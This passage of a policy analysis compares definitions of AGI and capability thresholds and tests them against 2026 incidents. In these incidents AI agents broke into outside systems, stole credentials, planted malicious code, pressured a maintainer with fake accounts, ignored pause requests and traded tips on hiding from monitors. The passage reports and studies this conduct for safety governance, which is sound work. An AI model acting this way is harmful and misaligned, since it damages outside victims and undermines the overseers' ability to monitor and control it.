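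OpenAI's Critical threshold is different because reaching it can halt development. The AI Futures Project's forecast suggests that the leading indicator had not been met in November, though it was perhaps only a year away. The pretraining data make the lagging indicator harder to rule out. OpenAI would do well to choose its measure of progress now, before a halt could interrupt a large training run.

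### From fixed commitments to plans

If Anthropic decides that it has crossed its threshold, it has no general duty to pause, because version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to do so if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company admitted that the situation it wanted to avoid, in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

Version 3.0 also introduced a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments" but goals on which it will publicly grade itself. By April the company had met its goal of launching security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals. But the company can miss a goal, explain why and carry on without breaking its own policy, which it could not do under the old commitment.

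Crossing the research threshold would trigger some firm commitments from Anthropic. It would have to delay if it were clearly ahead. If it had strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model had contained catastrophic risk, it would have to match those rivals' safety measures, and delay its work until it could.

Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and has no strong evidence that its competitors are safe. For example, Anthropic could cross the threshold in January while a rival is two months behind and nobody knows how good the rival's safeguards are. The policy then leaves the decision to Anthropic, which says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

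Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, still prefer this discretion to a promise nobody would keep. Their case is strongest for automated research, where a company would lose the most by pausing and a rival could gain the most. The same facts make discretion risky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Mowshowitz points out that the labs could choose to stop. Anthropic's policy leaves it free to do so, but it would have to decide when its models were improving fastest and its competitors were closest behind.

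## When each definition would have triggered

Five models released over 18 months show how much the definitions differ in practice: Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). Most of the definitions bind only one company or never became law, so this section tests each model against them as if they had all applied to it.

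### Five models against the same definitions

A plain "yes" or "no" in the table is a finding by the model's developer or by the researchers who wrote the definition. "Inferred" marks a judgment based on public evidence.

| Definition | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP (EU, Sanders–Casar pause) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
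| More than 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (inferred) | Unknown |
| A Sanders–Casar "precursor" trait | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Help for novices with known biological weapons, not ruled out | Yes | Yes | Yes (inferred) | Yes | Yes (inferred) |
| OpenAI's Critical level for biology | No (inferred) | No | Unknown | No | Unknown |
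| OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity | No (inferred) | No | Yes (inferred) | Yes | Yes (inferred) |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | No (inferred) | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| OpenAI's High level for AI research | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Anthropic's doubling of AI progress | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| NSA's covered frontier model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
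| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Better than people in most domains (Sanders–Casar) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI Score of 100% | No (inferred) | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| $100 billion in profit, actually earned | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
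| Better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |

The compute rows are inferred because developers rarely publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice the EU threshold in 2023. Flagship models from 2025 and 2026 probably exceeded the threshold too, though efficient models such as DeepSeek-R1 show that a model can stay below it.

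Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. If each chip performed 10^15 operations per second, about half the top low-precision speed of an Nvidia H100, together they would perform 10^20 per second and reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. Even at a tenth of that speed, they would take about four months.

The NSA and DeepMind rows are unknown throughout. The NSA may have a finished test but keeps it secret, while DeepMind published its definition but never listed the tasks. The precursor row is "yes" throughout because almost any chatbot has the deception trait.

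The most debatable official answer is OpenAI's finding that Astra "does not reach our High threshold" for AI self-improvement. By late 2026 the company's coding agents seemed to be worth at least as much as the mid-career engineer in the definition, so on public evidence alone, the better guess would have been that Astra did reach the threshold. OpenAI knows far more about its own research than outsiders do, but it was less cautious here than in biology, where it treats Astra as High without claiming to have proved it.

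The "no" for Mythos Preview on Anthropic's research threshold is also weakly supported. It comes from the August risk report, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### The order of the triggers

Some definitions were first met by models outside this group of five, so the dates below include those models too.

| Date | Definition | First model known to meet it | Months since the previous trigger |
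|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | More than 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | |
| May 2025 | Help for novices with biological weapons, not ruled out | Claude Opus 4 | 26 |
| February 2026 | High for cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex | 9 |
| September 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| November 2026 | Doubling of AI progress | Anthropic's models, disputed | 2 |
| Not by early December 2026 | Charter definition, $100 billion in profit | None | |

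The compute definition would have triggered first by a wide margin, but the EU duties that use it began only in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4's release.

By December 2026, no economic definition had triggered, and no model was known to have met a demanding definition based on breadth. Even so, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in September that "AGI has arrived," and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. A rule that used the word "AGI" without defining it could have triggered much earlier. *AGI Defined* reported that DeepMind's researchers already considered the large models of 2023 to be "emerging AGI."

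The order broadly supports an argument by Sarma and colleagues at RAND. They write that definitions of AGI imply "different timelines, different decision-relevant triggers, and different risk profiles," and that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI under any of them. They separate three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; people then use it widely; and it changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between countries. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread much faster, but a forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could still both be right.

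On this view, safety rules should respond to the first event, while policies on jobs and education can wait for evidence of the third. Profits come only with the second event, which is another reason not to use them as a safety trigger.

RAND's argument needs a qualification, because a domain-specific definition doesn't always trigger early. A demanding threshold for one skill can trigger after an easier threshold for general ability. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a single danger, and Astra was not close to it. Astra reached none of the company's provisional thresholds on the four current tests. On the test of predicting how well altered viral shells will package, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529.

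Sarma and colleagues also suggest two concrete signs that should make governments reconsider long timelines. The first is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself. If "several" means two 40-hour weeks, that is 80 hours of skilled human work. In November, METR reported a 27-hour time horizon for the best public models and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the best public models would reach 80 hours around May 2027. The second sign is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, which would be much harder to measure.

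### How single words move the date

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Evaluators track ten tasks. AI reaches the level of a typical adult on the first task in January 2026 and on another every three months after that. On each task, reaching the level of the best expert takes another 18 months.

| Compared with | "Most" tasks (6 of 10) | "Almost all" (9 of 10) | "All" (10 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
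| A typical adult | April 2027 | January 2028 | April 2028 |
| The best expert | October 2028 | July 2029 | October 2029 |

The wording moves the date by up to two and a half years, although everyone agrees on the facts. The word "all" is the riskiest choice because the date then depends entirely on the hardest task. If the tenth task takes AI five years longer, the dates in the last column move to April 2033 and October 2034, and the others don't change.

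The choice between "match" and "exceed," which lawmakers argue about, makes almost no difference to when safeguards are triggered here, because a model that is still improving passes the human level soon after reaching it. The choice matters more if progress stalls near that level or if the test can't measure anything higher. The scale from Hendrycks and colleagues gives full marks for either matching or exceeding the human level, so it can't be used to apply a rule that requires exceeding it.

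The comparison group matters more. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI," which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI," which covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects three to six years between them, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In an earlier post, he used "AGI" alone to mean better than typical performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Gary Marcus objected that this subtle redefinition "dramatically moves the goal posts." Marcus has a point about the label, because a reader who took "AGI" to mean the full human range would think Legg expected it several years earlier than he did.

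Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with no instructions, also leave open whether it outperforms the best humans. AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which is strong evidence that it outperforms a typical human. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

What counts as one system also affects the result of this test. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. With a pass mark of 90%, a regulator would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the adapter was part of "the model." The problem is larger when several models work together. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According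 to OpenAI, an unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it. Under a definition that covers AI systems collectively, the whole achievement would count, but under one that covers a single model, Astra's contribution would be only formalizing and checking the proof.

Some surveys of researchers have used the collective version. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey on when machines would "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Ten specialized systems that each covered a different tenth of the tasks would together meet that definition, even though none would meet it alone.

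### Demonstrated, or not ruled out

Requiring proof that a model has a capability, rather than acting when the capability can't be ruled out, would have delayed the trigger by 25 days in one case and by more than a year in another. OpenAI took 25 days to go from not ruling out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra to confirming them. In biology, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold in May 2025. Sixteen months later, OpenAI still described its High biology rating for Astra as precautionary and wrote that further laboratory studies with people might change it.

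Cyber evaluators can run an exploit and see whether it works. Biology evaluators need novices, a laboratory and weeks of supervised work, so a rule that required a demonstration might not trigger until several model generations later.

Scoring choices can have the same effect within a single test. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused to answer many of the questions. To avoid underestimating it, OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, which raised the score to 90%. Whether Astra passed the baseline therefore depended on whether it had to demonstrate the knowledge or OpenAI had to rule it out. A precautionary rule should use the higher score, because someone might later find a way around the refusals, but that score would be a poor basis for announcing that AI had surpassed the experts.

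### A gap of 69 years between two similar targets

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports the best-known evidence that wording affects forecasts, a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" until 2116.

In the survey, researchers predicted that full automation of labor would come 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, although the two targets are almost the same. The survey defines labor as fully automated when machines could be built to do any occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers." It defines high-level machine intelligence as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do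 every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

The order of the questions probably best explains the gap. Before the 774 respondents answered the question about full automation, they had to forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will naturally give a later date than someone asked about "tasks" in general. Sarma and colleagues instead explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would be a sensible reason if the survey hadn't told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption," though some may have ignored the instruction.

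The gap appeared in several surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, put the 50% date for full automation 122 years away, much later than for high-level machine intelligence. In 2022, the forecasts were 2164 for full automation and 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, a gap of 104 years. A year later, the date for full automation had moved 48 years earlier, while the date for high-level machine intelligence had moved only 13 years earlier.

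RAND's report also uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" for two different definitions. One requires outperforming humans at every task. The other is much less demanding and requires doing most professions as well as a typical human. A legislator who paired the 2047 forecast with the second definition would expect the easier milestone on the date researchers gave for the harder one.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and expert generalist forecasters slower still. But the gap is still a reason not to use expert forecasts to decide when a safeguard must be ready. Researchers placed two nearly identical targets 69 years apart, so a government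 could get almost any deadline it wanted by choosing which question to ask.

### The forecasts of late 2026

By November 2026 some forecasts had moved to within two years, but their definitions still differed. The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first, the Automated Coder, as the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when the company would rather rely on AI alone for research than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

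*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave dates for the two higher rungs. Two weeks later, Legg updated his own forecast, reportedly giving "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, reportedly expects AGI within three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

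| Forecaster | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Better than humans at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
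| Legg | Minimal AGI: what most people typically do | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |

Legg and the AI Futures Project disagree sharply, even though both give roughly even odds or better for a milestone before 2028, because their milestones differ. Legg gives 65% to minimal AGI, an AI that can do what ordinary people do. The AI Futures Project is forecasting a harder milestone, an AI that beats the best experts at virtually everything. Such an AI can almost certainly do what ordinary people do, so anyone who gives the harder milestone 65% must give minimal AGI at least about as much, and probably a good deal more.

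Definitions also explain part of the contrast with the 2023 survey. Lifland and colleagues also describe Top-Expert-Dominating AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which leaves out plumbing and surgery, while the survey's "every task" includes them. But this can't explain most of the roughly 20-year change, because the newer target is otherwise harder, comparing AI with the best experts rather than with human workers in general. Most of the change must come from new evidence and from who was asked, since the AI Futures Project has long expected faster progress than most researchers.

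With the definition held fixed, the choice of method matters much less. The project's dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher span about a year and a half, from February 2027 in a model fitted to METR's estimate of current progress to mid-2028 if the speed-up that staff report continues on its present trend. The group was surprised by the size of the speed-up from AI that it now infers from METR's report. In August, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to one that large.

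Other forecasts that month had different targets. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano's forecast is about harm, so it could come true before a model met any of the definitions of AGI.

A safeguard would start later than these dates, because someone must first establish that the system qualifies. Under Legg's proposed check, the system must pass tests of all the typical human cognitive tasks, and teams of people with full access to it must then search for months without finding a weak point. If a company built minimal AGI in December 2027 and the search took six months, a rule that required this result would trigger in June 2028, and the company could have used the system for its own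 research in the meantime.

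## How well each definition matches actual danger

An early trigger helps only if it comes before real danger. Evidence on this was scarce for years because AI had caused few serious accidents. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during tests, which made it possible to check whether any definition had triggered first.

### What went wrong in 2026

The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and it had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the attack to Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents running on this model got stuck on very hard tasks, found a way onto the internet and looked for the answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and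 obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset. The models also got into four accounts on other services, according to OpenAI (2026).

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

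Anthropic found four incidents in its own hacking tests. The models were instructed that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

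The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave models internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at one hacking challenge. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organizations without permission. Nine of the 10 came from Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* identifies the other model as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

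| Incident | Model | Official cyber rating at the time | Harm | Had a cyber definition triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Internal Model 1 | None published | Agents took over servers and obtained credentials and private data | Not publicly |
| Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Agents copied private test data to a public page | Yes, High |
| Medicare portal | An OpenAI agent | Unclear, but not Critical | Unauthorized access, with minor direct effects | Unclear |
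| Anthropic test | Claude Mythos 5 | None | 15 systems installed malicious software; the model entered a company's database | No |
| Anthropic test | Claude Opus 4.7 | None | The model copied a company's user data and deleted records | No |
| Anthropic test | Internal research model | None | The model broke into outside accounts, then stopped | No |
| Anthropic test | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | None | The model broke into outside systems | No |
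| UK AISI test | Claude Mythos 5 | None | None found | No |
| UK AISI test | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None found | Yes, High |

Anthropic's models have no rating because the company's policy sets no threshold for hacking. The Medicare agent can't have been rated Critical, because OpenAI first gave that rating in September, to GPT-6 Astra.

Most or all of these models probably also exceeded the EU's compute threshold, which is unrelated to hacking, but the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act until August 2, after all of these intrusions. No breadth-based or economic definition was close to triggering.

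### Were these misses?

Models without a Critical rating caused real intrusions. By the ordinary standard that a company's software shouldn't break into other companies, the Critical threshold missed the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach. By OpenAI's standard it had no misses, because nothing in the table came near the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that OpenAI counts as severe harm.

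OpenAI may also have applied the threshold too late. Internal Model 1 combined several previously unknown flaws to attack Hugging Face without human direction. This arguably met OpenAI's second definition of Critical, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets, although the model was only trying to solve its test tasks. OpenAI evidently disagreed but hasn't published its reasoning. Hugging Face may not count as hardened, and the agents pooled their work across many separate tests, whereas the definition concerns a single model.

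GPT-5.6 Sol's case is different because the model had already triggered the High threshold. The resulting safeguards protected customers but were not running in the test. OpenAI's framework also calls for protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, but a hacking test with more than a thousand agents evidently didn't have enough of that protection.

Those safeguards would probably have helped a lot. In a later test, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI's newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth.

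Developers remove these protections because a model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test, and its developer could wrongly conclude that it is below the threshold. A capability threshold therefore requires a dangerous test. Companies can make the test safer by isolating it properly, and they need to do so before they know the model's rating.

A threshold can also trigger correctly but lead to a safeguard that fails outside testing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against known chemical and biological weapons. Better definitions would not have closed that gap.

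### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most capability thresholds concern what a model can do if someone asks. In the 2026 incidents, nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) investigated why Mythos 5 submitted malicious code. They started with a summary of the model's work just before the submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the attack.

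With more of this information, Mythos 5 was more likely to answer that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they stated, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

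Newer models behaved better, which is a problem for any rule that assumes more capable models are more dangerous. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's decoy test, despite its higher cyber rating.

This objection is weaker when the danger is deliberate misuse, because a terrorist or criminal supplies the intention. Developers designed their thresholds largely for that case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic's scaling policy had so far come into force mainly to address misuse by people.

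A threshold for inclination would be sensible, but nobody knows how to measure inclination reliably. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main experiments because it too often recognized that it was in a simulation. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because it thought someone might be testing it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers therefore still rely heavily on ability, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its inclinations.

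### How much depends on limited ability

Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

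Misjudging a model's ability can greatly distort an estimate of risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, inclined to do so and able to get past the safeguards. If the chances of these are, for illustration, 1%, 20% and 50%, the total risk is 0.1% (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5). If the model turns out to be able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 10%. A hundredfold error like this is possible whenever a low estimate of total risk depends mainly on one small number.

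The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

The tests can't rule out such an error. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. Unless harder tests arrive soon, judgments that a model is below a threshold will depend increasingly on this kind of evidence.

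### Domain-specific definitions and the dangers they leave out

A domain-specific threshold is based on a known way of causing harm, so it helps developers choose safeguards. If a model is good at hacking, its developer can isolate it, filter requests for exploits and give defenders early access. A total score for intelligence or revenue would not point to those measures. The 2026 intrusions support this approach in one respect, because they all involved hacking, a skill OpenAI was already tracking.

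Developers choose which dangers to track, and they can drop one even if it hasn't become any smaller. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and AI autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

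There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion. The company tracks only harms that are severe and either sudden or impossible to remedy, while an influence campaign usually builds up over months and opponents can answer it. Testing how persuasive one message is also provides little evidence about whether thousands of messages would change an election. But Google DeepMind considered a similar danger and kept a threshold for manipulation, so the same model could trigger safeguards there but not at OpenAI.

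The Hugging Face attack exposed another danger that has no category of its own in OpenAI's framework. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they improvised a message board and began adopting one another's goals. One stopped because it recognized that the attack was unauthorized. After another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first one resumed as though it had permission. A hacking test on a single agent would not measure this tendency.

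A developer can add a category once it learns of a danger. This works well if the first example is a minor accident, but it comes too late if the first example is a catastrophe.

### Does loss of control require broad ability?

To escape human control for long, an AI system would need to plan, deceive people, break into computers and obtain money or hardware. A weakness in any of these could ruin the attempt. Supporters of a breadth-based definition can therefore argue that it tracks the risk of losing control better than a test of any one skill, and that it might catch a dangerous combination of skills nobody had thought to list.

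A low average score can hide a dangerous combination of skills as well as a single dangerous skill. Suppose evaluators score a model on ten abilities, and it gets 90 each for planning, deception and hacking but 30 for each of the other seven, for an average of 48. A breadth-based rule that requires an average of 80 would not trigger safeguards, but a rule that requires 80 in each of those three skills would.

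The Hugging Face agents also found a way around poor long-term memory, the weakness that lowered GPT-5's AGI Score. According to OpenAI, the message boards usually began when an agent left itself a note in an outside system. Other agents found the notes, added their own and continued the earlier agents' work without needing a humanlike memory.

The agents did real damage well before any model met a demanding breadth-based definition, even though they coordinated poorly. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. They also kept attacking Hugging Face after many of them had the right answer, because they thought the test would check how they got it. It didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing. Broader ability, including better judgment, might have made them more dangerous or led them to stop.

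### What economic measures add

Economic measures reflect how much people use a system, which no skill test does. Suppose 1% of a country's banks rely on a model for lending decisions in January and 40% do in December. If the model has a hidden flaw, up to 40 times as many banks could make the same mistake, even though its test scores haven't changed. Revenue and the share of work that AI does would reflect the increase in use. They can also show whether workers are losing bargaining power, or whether a few companies are gaining control over services that everyone needs.

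Frontier safety frameworks mostly leave out these serious harms. Mass unemployment could completely surprise a government that watched only for bioweapons and hacking.

Economic measures are almost useless, though, for accidents inside a laboratory, since a research model like Internal Model 1 never has any customers.

### Compute as an early warning

The Hugging Face case is an unexpectedly good argument for compute thresholds. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left the first message asking others for help. By May 26, an agent had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI had not yet begun the hacking tests that led to the attack. A rule that applies only after the finished model is tested would have taken effect too late to prevent the early misbehavior, whereas a compute rule could require isolation and monitoring from the first day of training.

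The same case shows that compute is a crude measure of danger. Internal Model 1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was responsible for most of the attack and Sol for only a small part. Compute also doesn't account for ordinary product safeguards, which can make a hundredfold difference to a model's behavior. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon, and a compute limit that covered Internal Model 1 could miss those that reach the same abilities with less compute.

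These faults matter less for a fairly cheap safeguard, such as isolating every large training run from the internet, than for a long pause.

### Sudden harm and gradual harm

The four kinds of definition disagree partly because they suit different kinds of harm.

A sudden harm, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid, may do most of its damage in the first event. A useful trigger has to come before that event, even if that means false alarms. Domain-specific thresholds suit these dangers best when they include a margin of safety and use compute as a first filter.

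Gradual harms leave time to measure and respond. Suppose AI displaces 0.5% of a country's workers each month, official statistics take six months to show it, and lawmakers need another 18 months to act. By then 12% of workers have lost their jobs. That is very bad, but the government can still pay, retrain or hire them. A two-year delay after the release of a new virus would be far worse. Economic definitions therefore suit effects on jobs and on the distribution of power, where their delay is tolerable.

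Loss of control could be sudden or gradual. A system might seize resources all at once, in which case tests for hacking, deception and planning matter most. Or people could hand over one decision after another, with no single step looking like an emergency, until they no longer had the knowledge or staff to take them back. In the gradual case, a breadth-based measure could help by showing how many kinds of work AI could take over, and an economic measure by showing how many it has already taken over.

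Gradual harms can also become irreversible. If a company used AI to gain control of most of a country's communications, it might be able to block laws that would limit it. Economic triggers meant to guard against concentrated power would therefore have to come much earlier than those meant to address job losses, while courts and legislatures could still enforce them.

### Few incidents and no catastrophe

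There have been too few accidents to judge how good any definition is. They also happened in an unusual setting, where developers or evaluators had told models to hack and had removed many of the models' safeguards. Anthropic thinks similar behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

The measured rates vary widely. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The tests differed in their models, tasks and internet access, so neither figure is a general accident rate.

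Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies responsible, whose first accounts can be too favorable. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Its first search had also missed the fourth incident. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity.

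Developers can also overlook incidents. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German programming wiki. The agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used the wiki for about two months to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

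Outside review is improving. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, although the company redacted nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's that month. But in its first assessment with much wider access, METR still could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

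The known cases are also skewed toward hacking, which leaves logs and victims who complain. A model that slowly changed people's political views, or gave a biologist one crucial piece of advice, might leave no obvious trace, so the lack of such cases in the 2026 record is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so thresholds can't be calibrated against one, and the absence of catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If developers had released 30 dangerous models, each with an independent 9% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 6% chance that none of them did (0.91^30). If the risk were 1% per model, that chance would be about 74%. Thirty safe releases would therefore be fairly good evidence against a 9% risk per model, but almost no evidence against a 1% risk.
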